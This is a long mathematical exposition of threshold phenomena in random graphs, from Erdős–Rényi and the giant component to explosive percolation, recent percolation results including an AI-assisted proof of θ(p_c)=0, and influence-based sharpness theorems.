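# Sharp thresholds in random graphs and the argument for sudden AI capabilities

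## What is a threshold, and when is it sharp?

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that each join two vertices. For example, the vertices might stand for towns and the edges for the railways between them. In a random graph, chance determines which pairs of vertices have an edge. In *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, Erdős and Rényi (1960) found that many properties of large random graphs have a threshold. This is a density of edges such that graphs well below it almost never have the property and graphs well above it almost always do. The theory of thresholds deals with where that density lies and how abrupt the change is.

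Erdős and Rényi hoped their random graphs might serve as a simplified model of growing railway, road or electricity networks. They conceded that a realistic model would have to drop the assumption that every connection is equally likely.

### Two ways to build a random graph

A graph on n vertices has N = n(n − 1)/2 possible edges, or 45 for ten vertices and 499,500 for a thousand. Erdős and Rényi started with no edges and added them one at a time, choosing each new edge at random from those still absent. After m steps, every graph with exactly m edges is equally likely.

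Edgar Gilbert had introduced a slightly different model in 1959. In G(n,p), each of the N possible edges is present with probability p, independently of the others, so the number of edges varies from one draw to the next. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the average is 4,995 edges, and a typical draw is within about 70 of that. Independence makes G(n,p) much easier to calculate with, and for most purposes the choice of model hardly matters. One exception is the property of having exactly m edges, which is certain after m steps of the process but improbable in a large G(n,p). For properties that extra edges cannot destroy, *Percolation on Finite Graphs* (Markbreit, 2026), a set of notes on lectures by Michael Krivelevich, proves that if m = Np and m is large, the graph with exactly m edges is at most about twice as likely to have the property as G(n,p) is. So if G(n,p) almost never has such a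 property, the same is true of the graph with m edges.

Results in this field usually hold "with high probability", meaning with probability tending to 1 as n grows. The edge probability p may depend on n, and in the interesting cases it often shrinks, like 1/n or (log n)/n. These results describe typical graphs, and unusual ones can behave very differently. A graph on 1,000 vertices can have 250,000 edges without containing a triangle, but a few thousand edges placed at random almost always produce one.

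### Why the probability rises with p

A property is monotone if adding edges can never destroy it. Containing a triangle is monotone, and so is being connected, meaning that a path of edges joins any two vertices. Having an odd number of edges is not monotone. Its probability climbs to about 1/2 and stays there until p is nearly 1, so there is no particular density at which the property appears. From here on, we consider only monotone properties. To exclude trivial cases, we also assume that the graph with no edges lacks the property and the graph with all N edges has it.

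Let f(p) be the probability that G(n,p) has the property. Adding edges cannot destroy the property, so f should rise with p. The proof uses a coupling, which builds two random graphs from the same random numbers.

Suppose each possible edge gets an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and let G_p consist of the edges whose number is at most p. Each edge is included independently with probability p, so G_p is a copy of G(n,p). If G_q is built from the same numbers with q > p, it contains every edge of G_p. G_q therefore has the property whenever G_p does, so f(p) ≤ f(q). The inequality is strict because, as Zhao points out in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, there is a positive probability that all N numbers land between p and q, in which case G_p has no edges and G_q has all of them.

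The same construction shows that f is continuous. G_p and G_q can differ only if at least one of the N numbers lands between p and q, which has probability at most N(q − p). So f(q) − f(p) ≤ N(q − p), and the curve has no jumps. We can also compute f(p) by adding up the probabilities of all the graphs that have the property. A graph with m edges contributes p^m (1 − p)^(N−m), so f is a polynomial in p and therefore continuous.

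The random numbers also connect the two models. As p rises from 0 to 1, edges enter G_p one by one, in the order of their numbers. That order is uniformly random, so this is the edge-by-edge process with p as time. In every run, the property appears instantaneously at some value of p and remains from then on. That value varies between runs, and f(p) is the probability that the property has appeared by p. If f is steep, the property appears at nearly the same value of p in nearly all runs.

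Because f increases continuously and strictly from 0 to 1, it equals 1/2 at exactly one point, the critical probability p_c. The choice of 1/2 is a convention, and Filmus (2019) notes in *Random Graphs* that any other constant would do.

### Every monotone property has a threshold

Continuity doesn't determine how quickly the probability rises as p increases. Zhao imagines a property whose probability is between 10% and 90% at both p = 1/n and p = (log n)/n, for all large n. These densities differ by a factor of log n, which grows without limit, so the property would have no threshold in any useful sense. Bollobás and Thomason proved in *Threshold Functions* (1986) that no monotone property behaves like this.

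A short modern argument gives the result. Suppose that f(p) = ε, where ε is small. Take k independent copies of G(n,p) on the same vertices and lay them on top of one another, keeping every edge that appears in at least one copy. An edge is absent from this union only if it is absent from all k copies, so the union is itself a random graph with independent edges, and its edge probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is at most kp. By monotonicity, if even one copy has the property, the union has it. The union can fail only if every copy fails, and the probability of that is (1 − ε)^k. Since raising the edge probability to the full kp can only help,

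1 − f(kp) ≤ (1 − ε)^k.

If k is large enough that (1 − ε)^k is at most ε, then multiplying p by k raises the probability from ε to at least 1 − ε. Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, gives the size of k as roughly log(1/ε)/ε, which doesn't depend on n or the property. To get from 1% to 99%, k = 459 is always enough, and to get from 10% to 90%, k = 22 is.

This argument rules out Zhao's imaginary property only when log n exceeds 22, which requires a graph of about 3.6 billion vertices. Results about what happens as n tends to infinity can leave many possibilities open at sizes that occur in practice.

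Applied at p_c, the same inequality shows that the probability is above 99% at 7p_c, since the chance of not having the property is at most (1/2)^7, or 1/128, and below 1% at p_c/69. Bollobás and Thomason's own proof instead fixed the number of edges and used the Kruskal–Katona theorem, which gives a lower bound on the number of smaller sets contained in the members of a family of sets, but their explicit bounds give the same 7 and 69.

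Formally, a function p_0(n) is a threshold for a property if f(p) tends to 0 whenever p/p_0 tends to 0, and to 1 whenever p/p_0 tends to infinity. This defines the threshold only up to a constant factor, so if 1/n² is a threshold, 5/n² is too. In *Thresholds and expectation thresholds*, Kahn and Kalai prefer to use p_c, which is always a threshold and has a single value for each n.

Bollobás and Thomason noted that the upper half of the theorem has no content if p_c does not shrink as n grows, because p cannot become many times larger than p_c without passing 1. For a property with p_c = 1/2, knowing that it is very likely at 7p_c is useless because 7p_c is greater than 1.

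### Coarse and sharp

The threshold window is the range of p over which f climbs from ε to 1 − ε. The theorem of Bollobás and Thomason shows that its width is at most a constant times p_c. The threshold is sharp if the width divided by p_c tends to 0 as n grows, for every fixed ε. Otherwise it is coarse. With a sharp threshold, a density any fixed percentage above p_c, even 1%, makes the property almost certain once n is large enough, and a density the same percentage below p_c makes it almost impossible. With a coarse threshold, the outcome stays in doubt over a range of densities that differ by a constant factor, however large the graph. Erdős and Rényi had a version of this distinction in 1960.

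Two toy properties show the difference. Both depend only on how many of the N possible edges are present, so we can treat the edges as N flips of a biased coin.

The first example is the property of having at least one edge. The probability of no edges is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np) when p is small. The property therefore has probability 1% at p ≈ 0.01005/N and 99% at p ≈ 4.605/N. The threshold is coarse because p has to grow about 458-fold between these two points for any large N. Up to rounding, no monotone property needs a larger increase, because the union of k copies has no edges exactly when every copy has none, which makes the bound from the argument above nearly exact.

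Another example is the property of having more than half of the possible edges. The number of edges averages Np and, near p = 1/2, has a standard deviation of about √N/2. With N = 10,000, close to the number of possible edges on 142 vertices, the standard deviation is about 50 edges. The probability of having the property rises from 1% to 99% as p goes from about 0.488 to 0.512. Over that range, the average number of edges goes from about 2.3 standard deviations below N/2 to 2.3 above it. The width of this window in p shrinks like 1/√N while p_c stays at 1/2, so the threshold is sharp.

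| Property | N | p at 1% | p_c | p at 99% | Width | Width ÷ p_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one edge | 10,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.000069 | 0.00046 | 0.00046 | 6.6 |
| At least one edge | 1,000,000 | 0.000000010 | 0.00000069 | 0.0000046 | 0.0000046 | 6.6 |
| More than half the edges | 10,000 | 0.488 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| More than half the edges | 1,000,000 | 0.4988 | 0.5000 | 0.5012 | 0.0023 | 0.0047 |

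The column of widths gives absolute widths, but sharpness depends on the width relative to p_c. At N = 10,000 the coarse threshold's window is about fifty times narrower than the sharp one's, and at N = 1,000,000 about five hundred times narrower. On a plot with p running from 0 to 1, the one-edge curve would look like a vertical step at the left-hand edge. But its p_c is also tiny, and the window never narrows relative to p_c. For any property whose p_c tends to 0, the theorem of Bollobás and Thomason implies that the absolute width also tends to 0, but the threshold can still be coarse. Some general theorems bound the absolute width of the window, and others bound the width relative to p_c. The difference doesn't matter when p_c is near 1/2. For a sparse graph, where p_c may be close to 1/n, a bound on the absolute width can be true without showing whether the threshold is sharp.

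The convention of dividing the window's width by p_c suits sparse graphs but gives odd results when p_c is close to 1. For example, having all N possible edges mirrors having at least one. Both properties have windows about 4.6/N wide, but the all-edges property has a p_c close to 1, so its threshold is sharp by the definition. If we instead use the probability that an edge is missing, 1 − p, its threshold is exactly as gradual as that of the one-edge property.

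Finding p_c and deciding whether the threshold is sharp are separate problems, and Zhao notes that some results establish sharpness without finding p_c. Determining the exact width of the window is a third problem. Perkins knows of no general principle for the width beyond the division into sharp and coarse, and regards determining even its order of magnitude as a sign that the property is almost completely understood.

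### What stays smooth

Sharpness is defined for a whole sequence of graphs as n grows, so no single graph size has a sharp or coarse threshold. For any finite n, the curve f is a polynomial whose slope never exceeds N. For the majority property with N = 10,000, the slope at the midpoint is about 80, so raising p from 0.500 to 0.501 lifts the probability steeply but continuously, from about 50% to about 58%. Perkins contrasts this with phase transitions in physics, such as the freezing of water. In the mathematical theory, those are points where some quantity or one of its derivatives is discontinuous, and they exist only in infinite systems.

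Sharpness also describes the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the quantity behind the event may change gradually. As the probability of a majority rises from 1% to 99%, the average number of edges rises from about 4,884 to about 5,117, an increase of less than 5%. That average is always proportional to p, and the probability changes abruptly because the event depends on whether the count has passed 5,000.

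## How does the giant component appear?

A component of a graph is a connected piece with no edges leading out of it. In 1960 Erdős and Rényi found that the component sizes in a random graph with n vertices depend on whether the number of edges is below or above n/2. If it is below n/2 by any fixed percentage, every component is tiny. If it is above n/2 by any fixed percentage, one component, called the giant component, contains a fixed positive fraction of the vertices, and the others are still tiny. In a random graph with a million vertices and 450,000 edges, the largest component typically has a few hundred vertices. With 550,000 edges, it has about 176,000.

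If p = c/n, each vertex has about c edges on average and the whole graph has about cn/2. The giant component appears as c passes 1.

### Exploring one component

We can find the component of a vertex v by listing its neighbours, then their new neighbours, and so on. Each of the other n − 1 vertices is joined to v with probability c/n, so v has about c neighbours on average. While we have found only a small fraction of the n vertices, almost all of them are still available, so each vertex we examine also leads to about c new ones on average. The number of new vertices from each examined vertex approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the value k probability e^(−c) c^k / k!.

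The exploration therefore behaves like a branching process, a model of a family tree in which every individual independently has a random number of children. The generations have average sizes 1, c, c², c³ and so on. If c < 1, these add up to 1/(1 − c), so a vertex's component has about ten vertices on average when c = 0.9. If c > 1, the averages grow without limit, but a family can still die out early. When c = 2, for example, the first individual has no children with probability e^(−2), or about 14%.

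Let γ be the probability that the family survives for ever. It dies out exactly when the line of every child dies out, and each line does so independently with probability 1 − γ. As Markbreit shows, summing over the possible numbers of children gives

1 − γ = Σ e^(−c) (c^k / k!) (1 − γ)^k = e^(−c) e^(c(1 − γ)) = e^(−cγ).

The value γ = 0 always solves this equation. For c ≤ 1 it is the only solution between 0 and 1, so the family dies out with certainty. For c > 1 there is exactly one positive solution, which is the survival probability.

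In the graph, γ is the fraction of vertices whose exploration becomes large. To show that these vertices form a single component, we have to rule out several large components of similar size. Markbreit's notes prove this in two stages. First, counting the possible components shows that, with high probability, none has a size between a constant times log n and a small constant times n. This leaves at most a constant number of large components. The second stage, called sprinkling, holds back a few of the random edges and adds them at the end. Suppose each missing edge then appears with probability (log n)/n². Two components with βn vertices each have β²n² possible edges between them, and the probability that none of these appears is about n^(−β²). This tends to 0, so the large components merge into one.

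Once the giant exists, the equation also describes the probability that a vertex is outside it. A vertex is outside if it has no edge to any of the giant's γn vertices, which has probability (1 − c/n)^(γn), or about e^(−cγ).

| c | Edges per vertex | γ, the giant's share of the vertices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.505 | 0.020 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.176 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.314 |
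| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.940 |

These are limits as n grows. The skill-graph models of language models in a later section reuse the equation behind them. The giant component contains most of the vertices well before the graph becomes connected. At c = 3, about 6% of the vertices are still outside it, and many of those have no edges.

### The double jump

Erdős and Rényi also studied the largest component when the number of edges is very close to n/2. Its size is then of order n^(2/3), compared with log n below the transition and n above it. They called this change from log n to n^(2/3) to n a double jump. With a million vertices, the largest component has a few dozen vertices at c = 0.5, roughly 10,000 at c = 1 and about 583,000 at c = 1.5.

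The three sizes come from a count of components that are trees, meaning that they contain no cycles. Nearly all small components are of this kind. The expected number of trees with k vertices is, by Markbreit's calculation, about

(n/c) (k^(k−2) / k!) (c e^(−c))^k.

For large k, Stirling's approximation for k! turns this into roughly

n (c e^(1−c))^k / (c √(2π) k^(5/2)).

The quantity c e^(1−c) is below 1 for every c except 1; for example, it is 0.82 at c = 0.5 and 0.74 at c = 2. For these values of c, the expected number of trees with k vertices therefore falls exponentially with k, and it drops below one when k is a constant multiple of log n. At c = 1 the exponential factor disappears and only the power of k remains. The expected number of trees with k or more vertices is then of order n/k^(3/2), which drops below one when k passes n^(2/3).

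The same formula explains why the other components stay small after the giant forms. For every c > 1 there is a value x < 1 with x e^(−x) = c e^(−c), and the vertices outside the giant form a graph much like a random graph with average degree x. At c = 2, x is about 0.41. Components of intermediate size are common only near c = 1. As c increases further, the giant absorbs the larger of the remaining components first, because a component with more vertices is more likely to gain an edge to the giant.

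### Inside the critical window

The double jump results from fixing c and then letting n grow. For any finite n, the largest component passes through all the sizes in between as edges arrive. To see this happen, c has to approach 1 as n grows, and the right rate turns out to be

c = 1 + λn^(−1/3), or equivalently p = 1/n + λn^(−4/3),

where λ can be any fixed number, positive or negative. With a million vertices, raising λ by 1 raises p by 1%, which adds about 5,000 edges to the 500,000 present at the centre of the window. The row for c = 1.01 in the table above corresponds to λ = 1 at this size. A million vertices is therefore too few for γ = 0.020 to be a reliable prediction there.

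The exponents come from comparing the average change in the number of vertices waiting to be examined, called the drift, with its random fluctuations. Each step of the exploration examines one vertex, so the number waiting changes by the number of new vertices found minus one. After k steps, about n − k vertices are still undiscovered, and the drift per step is about c(1 − k/n) − 1, which is roughly λn^(−1/3) − k/n when c = 1 + λn^(−1/3). If k is of order n^(2/3), both terms are of order n^(−1/3), and their totals over n^(2/3) steps are of order n^(1/3). The random fluctuations over the same number of steps are of order √(n^(2/3)), which is also n^(1/3). When c is much further from 1, the drift ends every exploration early if c is below 1 and carries some explorations to a giant component if c is above 1.

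Béla Bollobás located the window up to a logarithmic factor in *The Evolution of Random Graphs* (1984), and Tomasz Łuczak removed that factor in 1990. *On the Critical Window for Adaptable 2-Colorability* (Snow, 2026) gives the component sizes on either side of the window. Here λ tends to infinity, however slowly. At c = 1 − λn^(−1/3), the largest component has order n^(2/3) (log λ)/λ² vertices, and no component has more than one cycle. At c = 1 + λn^(−1/3), the largest has order λn^(2/3), and every other component is smaller by a factor that grows with λ. The estimate above the window agrees with the table, where γ is about 2(c − 1) for c near 1, so γn is about 2λn^(2/3).

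Between these two regimes, several components of order n^(2/3) exist at once, and they merge as edges arrive. Two components with a and b vertices have ab possible edges between them, so a small increase δ in p joins them with probability about abδ. If a = xn^(2/3), b = yn^(2/3) and δ is n^(−4/3) times a small increase in λ, the powers of n cancel, so the two components merge at rate xy as λ increases, whatever the size of the graph. Large components therefore merge with one another faster than small ones do, and one soon outgrows the rest.

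David Aldous showed in *Brownian excursions, critical random graphs and the multiplicative coalescent* (1997) that inside the window, the component sizes divided by n^(2/3) converge to the lengths of the stretches that a random path with drift λ − s at time s spends above its previous minimum. These lengths are random, so the largest component's scaled size varies from one graph to the next even in the limit. In *The Birth of the Giant Component* (1993), Janson, Knuth, Łuczak and Pittel had earlier tracked components with more edges than vertices. The probability that a run of the edge-by-edge process never has more than one such component at a time tends to 5π/18, or about 87%. In most runs, then, the first such component remains the only one and grows into the giant.

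The window can have the same form on other networks. *Critical percolation on the discrete torus in high dimensions* (2025) locates a corresponding window for a high-dimensional grid whose opposite sides are joined, and shows that just above this window the largest component is much larger than V^(2/3), where V is the number of vertices.

### A sharp event and a continuous size

The appearance of the giant is often described as sudden, and whether it is depends on what we measure. For a chosen fraction ε, consider the event that some component has at least εn vertices. This is a monotone property, and its threshold is sharp. The largest component is almost always close to γn when c > 1, so the event switches from very unlikely to very likely at the density where γ = ε. Solving the equation for c puts that density at

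c = −ln(1 − ε)/ε.

| Required share of the vertices, ε | Threshold in c |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 |
| 10% | 1.054 |
| 50% | 1.386 |
| 90% | 2.558 |
| 99% | 4.652 |

Each of these events has a sharp threshold, but the fraction γ itself grows continuously. Taking logarithms in 1 − γ = e^(−cγ) and expanding for small γ gives

c = 1 + γ/2 + γ²/3 + …

As c decreases towards 1, γ therefore decreases to 0, and just above c = 1 it is about 2(c − 1). The graph of γ is flat at zero up to c = 1, where it has a corner and starts to rise. Physicists call this a continuous phase transition because γ does not jump.

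A calculation for a million vertices shows how the two descriptions are compatible. Near c = 1.386, the size of the giant is approximately normal with a standard deviation of about 1,600 vertices. The probability that it contains at least half the vertices rises from 1% to 99% as c increases by less than 1%, from about 1.382 to 1.391. Over the same range, the giant's typical share rises only from about 49.6% to 50.4%. As with the majority property, the underlying quantity changes smoothly through the cutoff, and a cutoff of 40% or 60% would give an equally abrupt switch at a different density.

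Raising the cutoff from 1% to 99% more than quadruples the density at which the switch occurs. The value c = 1 is more plausibly a property of the graph itself, because γ first becomes positive there for any cutoff, however small.

### Can the size of the giant jump?

The continuity of γ might depend on adding edges without regard to the existing graph. Dimitris Achlioptas had suggested offering two random edges at each step and adding only one of them. Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer simulated a version of this process in *Explosive Percolation in Random Networks* (2009). Their product rule multiplies the sizes of the two components that each candidate edge would join, and adds the edge with the smaller product. This makes large components less likely to merge. The giant component appears later, at about 0.89 edges per vertex instead of 0.5, but then grows very fast.

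They counted the edges added between the last time the largest component had fewer than √n vertices and the first time it had more than n/2. When edges arrive at random, this number is about 0.19n, because the transition begins at 0.5 edges per vertex and the largest component reaches half the vertices at 0.69. Under the product rule, the number was less than 2n^(2/3) in the simulations. For a million vertices, that is fewer than 20,000 edges, compared with about 193,000 when edges arrive at random. Since n^(2/3)/n tends to 0 as n grows, the results suggested that, in the limit, the largest component's share of the vertices jumps from zero to more than a half at a single edge density. They called this explosive percolation.

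In *Explosive Percolation Is Continuous* (2011), Oliver Riordan and Lutz Warnke proved that the size of the largest component does not jump. Their theorem covers the product rule and any other rule that picks each edge from among a fixed number of randomly chosen vertices. Under such a rule, the largest component does not grow from a negligible fraction of the n vertices to any fixed positive fraction within a number of steps negligible compared with n, except with a probability that tends to 0 as n grows.

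A rule that chooses among a bounded number of random vertices cannot keep large components apart for long enough to produce a jump. A jump would need many moderately large components that together contain a fixed fraction α of the vertices and are ready to merge almost at once. If the rule uses ℓ random vertices per step, all ℓ lie in these components with probability about α^ℓ, and then any edge the rule selects joins two of their vertices. This happens in a fixed fraction of steps, so the components begin to merge while they are still accumulating.

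Without the bound on the number of choices, the giant component can appear in a real jump. Suppose each step joins the two smallest components in the entire graph. The components then stay nearly equal in size. After n − √n steps there are √n of them, each with roughly √n vertices, and only √n more steps merge them all.

The simulations wrongly suggested a jump because a continuous curve can be extremely steep. In *Explosive Percolation Transition is Actually Continuous*, da Costa, Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes (2010) found that, for a closely related rule, the giant component's share of the graph grows like the distance from the transition raised to a power of about 1/18. Moving a thousand times closer to the transition therefore shrinks the giant component by only about a third. In the ordinary random graph, where the growth is linear, the same move would shrink it a thousandfold. Distinguishing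 such a steep curve from a true jump by simulation would require an enormous graph.

### Networks other than the complete graph

Percolation keeps each edge of a network independently with probability p. G(n,p) is percolation on the complete graph, in which an edge joins every pair of vertices. Simon Broadbent and John Hammersley introduced percolation in 1957 to model fluid passing through a porous material, where the kept edges represent open channels.

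In August 2026, Christoph, Morawski and Wigderson proved in *The critical probability for percolation on finite graphs* that the critical probability for essentially any finite network is 1/r, where r is the network's spectral radius. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which vertices are joined. It equals d if every vertex has d edges, and in general it is at least the average number of edges per vertex. If p is above 1/r by a fixed percentage, some component has at least a constant times r vertices. If p is below 1/r by a fixed percentage, the largest component has at most a constant times the square root of the number of vertices. Each bound holds with probability as close to 1 as desired, for a suitable constant. For the complete graph, r = n − 1, which gives the familiar transition at about 1/n.

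"Large" here means large compared with r, so a large component may still be a small part of the whole network. Christoph and colleagues give the example of a network made of many separate complete graphs, each with d + 1 vertices. However many edges survive, no component can have more than d + 1 vertices, so none is giant on the scale of the whole network. A theorem that guarantees a giant component must therefore assume that the network is well connected to begin with.

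Two other results from 2026 concern infinite networks, where the counterpart of a giant component is an infinite component, usually called an infinite cluster. At every p, the probability that an infinite cluster exists is either 0 or 1, so the critical probability p_c is the point at which it switches from 0 to 1. The counterpart of γ is θ(p), the probability that a given vertex belongs to an infinite cluster.

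*Supercritical sharpness of percolation* (Diskin, Easo and colleagues, 2026) proves that large finite components are extremely rare above p_c in every infinite transitive network, meaning one that looks the same from each vertex. Examples include grids in any dimension and infinite trees in which every vertex has the same number of edges. Let Φ(n) be the smallest number of edges leading out of any finite set of at least n vertices. For every p > p_c there is a constant a > 0 such that the probability that a given vertex's component is finite but has at least n vertices is at most e^(−aΦ(n)). In a three-dimensional grid Φ(n) is about 6n^(2/3), so a set of a million vertices has at least 60,000 edges leading out of it. Mathematicians already knew that below p_c the probability of a component with at least n vertices falls exponentially in n.

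The proof uses sprinkling. It first shows that, for a small ε and any t up to a constant times Φ, a large finite set of vertices has at least t boundary edges from which an open path leads to infinity, with probability at least (1 − ε/2)^t. If each of these edges then opens with probability ε, the set stays cut off from infinity with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. Comparing the two bounds shows that a large finite component has probability at most ((1 − ε)/(1 − ε/2))^t, which decreases exponentially in t.

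"Sharpness" here concerns how rare large finite components are on each side of p_c, which is different from a sharp threshold, and the theorem does not imply that θ jumps. The infinite cluster can contain a very small share of the vertices when p is only slightly above p_c, provided that the remaining vertices are mostly in small components. Quanta Magazine's *‘Stunning’ Percolation Proof Solves Decades-Old Puzzle About Phase Transitions* therefore overstates the result when it describes fluid as covering nearly the whole network at any probability above the critical one. The theorem applies only to infinite networks, although Easo (2025), in *Percolation on transitive graphs*, had developed a theory of finite transitive networks that links the infinite case to the giant component of Erdős and Rényi.

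Whether θ jumps at p_c was a separate question, and it was still open for three-dimensional grids. A general argument shows that θ(p) approaches θ(p_c) as p decreases to p_c. So θ grows continuously from zero, as γ does, if there is no infinite cluster at p_c and θ(p_c) = 0, but it jumps if there is one. Harris and Kesten settled the question for two dimensions. *Robust construction of the incipient infinite cluster in high dimensional critical percolation* (2025) credits Hara and Slade with settling it for dimensions 19 and above, and Fitzner and van der Hofstad with extending the result down to dimension 11. In August 2026, Cerf's *θ(p_c, ℤ^d) = 0?* still called the three-dimensional case the main open question in percolation theory.

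In September 2026 a proof by Anthropic's model Claude, checked in the proof-verification language Lean, settled all the remaining cases. It establishes that θ(p_c) = 0 for percolation on the edges of the d-dimensional grid, for every d ≥ 2. The route came from Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan, who had shown in 2024 that the result would follow from an inequality about finite networks. In the form that Gouéré (2026), in *On the proof of the Kozma-Nitzan conjecture*, gives, take a vertex s, a set of vertices A and a target vertex t. Then

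P(s is connected to both A and t) ≥ P(s is connected to A) × min P(a is connected to t),

where the minimum runs over the vertices a in A. Put differently, if we learn that s is connected to A, then s is at least as likely to reach t as the worst-placed vertex of A is. This sounds obvious, but learning which parts of A are connected to s also reveals something about missing edges, and those could make t harder to reach. The mathematician Gil Kalai wrote on the blog Combinatorics and more that many specialists had expected a counterexample.

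Kozma and Nitzan used the inequality to argue by contradiction. Blanc-Renaudie (2026) summarises their argument in *Notes on Kozma and Nitzan's proof of θ(p_c) = 0*. If the grid had an infinite cluster at p_c, then so would a slab of the grid that is infinite in two directions and finite in the others, which an earlier theorem rules out. Claude proved the missing inequality. Blanc-Renaudie found the original write-up almost unreadable and reconstructed a much shorter proof, which establishes a stronger inequality by removing the vertices of A one at a time. OpenAI soon produced a second proof based on similar ideas, and also showed that infinite networks with finitely many kinds of vertex have no infinite cluster at p_c, as long as p_c < 1.

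The result doesn't determine how fast θ rises above p_c. Simulations of the three-dimensional grid suggest that θ grows like (p − p_c)^0.42, which has infinite slope at p_c even though θ doesn't jump there.

The transition can be discontinuous even when edges are independent. Michael Aizenman and Charles Newman proved in 1986 that θ jumps in some one-dimensional models where any two points can be joined, with a probability that falls like the inverse square of the distance between them. *No infinite cluster at criticality for long-range percolation with fast-decaying interactions* (2026) treats models in which the connection probability falls faster with distance, and there the transition is continuous.

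## What makes a property switch on quickly?

We can calculate the window of the majority property from the normal distribution and the density at which the giant component appears from a branching process, but few properties have such formulas. General theorems about sharpness instead start from the slope of f(p), the probability that G(n,p) has the property. If f is steep wherever its value is between ε and 1 − ε, the threshold window is narrow. Grigory Margulis in 1974 and Lucio Russo in 1981 showed that the slope depends only on how often single edges decide the outcome.

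### The slope is a count of pivotal edges

A possible edge e is pivotal if, given the random outcome for every other edge, the property holds with e and fails without it. Otherwise the property holds or fails regardless of e, because a monotone property cannot hold only without e. For connectivity, e is pivotal when the other edges leave exactly two components and e would join them. The influence of e, written I_e, is the probability that e is pivotal.

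To find the slope of f, give each possible edge its own probability, and let F be the probability of the property as a function of all N of them. If e has probability p_e, then

F = p_e × P(property, given e present) + (1 − p_e) × P(property, given e absent).

Neither of the conditional probabilities involves p_e, so the derivative of F with respect to p_e is the first minus the second. That difference is the probability that the property holds with e and fails without it, which is I_e. Now set all N probabilities equal to p and raise them together. By the chain rule, the slope is the sum of the separate derivatives:

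f′(p) = Σ I_e.

This is the Russo–Margulis lemma. The sum on the right is the total influence, which is also the average number of pivotal edges.

The two toy properties from the first section confirm the formula. For the property of having at least one edge, e is pivotal when the other N − 1 edges are all absent. This has probability (1 − p)^(N−1), so the total influence is N(1 − p)^(N−1), which is the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the property of having more than half the edges, with N even, e is pivotal when exactly N/2 of the others are present. At p = 1/2 this has probability about √(2/(πN)), so the total influence is about √(2N/π). With N = 10,000, each edge is pivotal about 0.8% of the time, which gives the slope of about 80 mentioned earlier.

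At its own p_c, the one-edge property has a slope of about N/2, or 5,000 for N = 10,000, yet its threshold is coarse. Sharpness depends on p f′(p), the rise in probability per proportional increase in p, which equals the average number of edges that are both present and pivotal. At p_c, this number is about 40 for the majority property with the same N, and it grows like √N. For the one-edge property it is about 0.35 for any large N, because an edge that is present is pivotal only if it is the only edge in the graph.

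Since f cannot rise by more than 1, if p f′(p) is at least K throughout the window, then log p increases by at most 1/K across it. A threshold is therefore sharp if, for every fixed ε, the average number of present pivotal edges tends to infinity throughout the window.

### Influence cannot be spread too thinly

The lemma turns a question about windows into one about influences, which can be small. For example, the property that the edge joining vertices 1 and 2 is present has probability p, so its slope is 1 everywhere. That edge has influence 1 and all the others have influence 0. Perkins notes that a rule of this kind is called a dictator in voting theory.

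At p = 1/2, no property has a total influence below 4f(1 − f), and the dictator attains this minimum. The quantity f(1 − f) is the variance of the yes-or-no outcome. It is largest, at 1/4, when the property has probability 1/2. It follows at once that some edge has influence at least 4f(1 − f)/N, because the largest influence is at least the average. In 1988 Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial improved this by a factor of order log N. They proved that at p = 1/2 some edge has influence at least

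c × f(1 − f) × (log N)/N,

where c is a positive constant that depends on neither N nor the property. The theorem covers any yes-or-no function of N independent fair coin flips, whether or not the flips represent edges.

The factor log N is the best possible, as an example by Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial shows. It divides the coins into groups called tribes, and the property holds if at least one tribe is all heads. With 7,100 fair coins in 710 tribes of ten, the property has probability almost exactly 1/2. A coin is pivotal if the other nine in its tribe are heads and no other tribe is all heads, which has probability about 0.00098. The total influence is therefore about 6.9, compared with about 67 for the majority of 7,100 coins.

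### Why the logarithm appears

The proof expands the property as a sum of simple functions, much as Fourier analysis expands a sound into pure tones. Let g be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it fails. Code each edge as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and for any set S of edges let χ_S be the product of the codes of its members. Then g has a unique expansion

g = Σ ĝ(S) χ_S

over all sets S, with numerical coefficients ĝ(S). At p = 1/2 the products χ_S are uncorrelated, and each has mean square 1. The variance V of g is therefore the sum of the squares ĝ(S)² over all non-empty sets. Call ĝ(S)² the weight of S.

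Changing the state of e affects only the products that include e. This gives I_e = 4 Σ ĝ(S)², where the sum runs over the sets containing e. When we add up the influences of all the edges, a set with k members appears k times, so

total influence = 4 Σ |S| ĝ(S)² = 4Vm,

where m is the average size of a non-empty set, with each set counted in proportion to its weight. Non-empty sets have at least one member, which proves the lower bound 4V. Improving it by a factor of log N requires showing that m is of order log N.

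This comes from hypercontractivity, an inequality about noise that Aline Bonami, Leonard Gross and William Beckner obtained independently. Adding random noise to the edges and averaging over it smooths a function by multiplying the coefficient of each set S by ρ^|S|, where ρ < 1 depends on the amount of noise. Hypercontractivity limits how much of a function can remain after this smoothing. The limit is especially strict for the indicator of a rare event (the function that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise), because such a function consists mostly of isolated spikes, which noise flattens.

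The rare event here is that e is pivotal. With ρ² = 1/3, the inequality gives

4 Σ 3^(1−|S|) ĝ(S)² ≤ I_e^(3/2),

where the sum again runs over sets containing e. Without the powers of 3, the left-hand side would be I_e. If I_e is 1/10,000, then the shrinking has to reduce the sum at least a hundredfold. This is possible only if much of the weight is on sets with several members.

Suppose that every edge has the same influence, as will be the case for graph properties. Each influence is then 4Vm/N. Adding the inequality over all N edges bounds the combined sum on the left by N(4Vm/N)^(3/2). The combined sum is itself at least 4V × 3^(−m), because 3^(−x) is a convex function and so its average is at least its value at the average. Since 4V is at most 1, the two bounds combine to give

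3^m × m^(3/2) ≥ √N.

So m must grow at least in proportion to log N. The inequality requires m to be at least 4.1 with a thousand vertices, or 499,500 possible edges, and at least 9.2 with a million vertices. The slope of a graph property with p_c = 1/2 must therefore meet the same minimums at that point.

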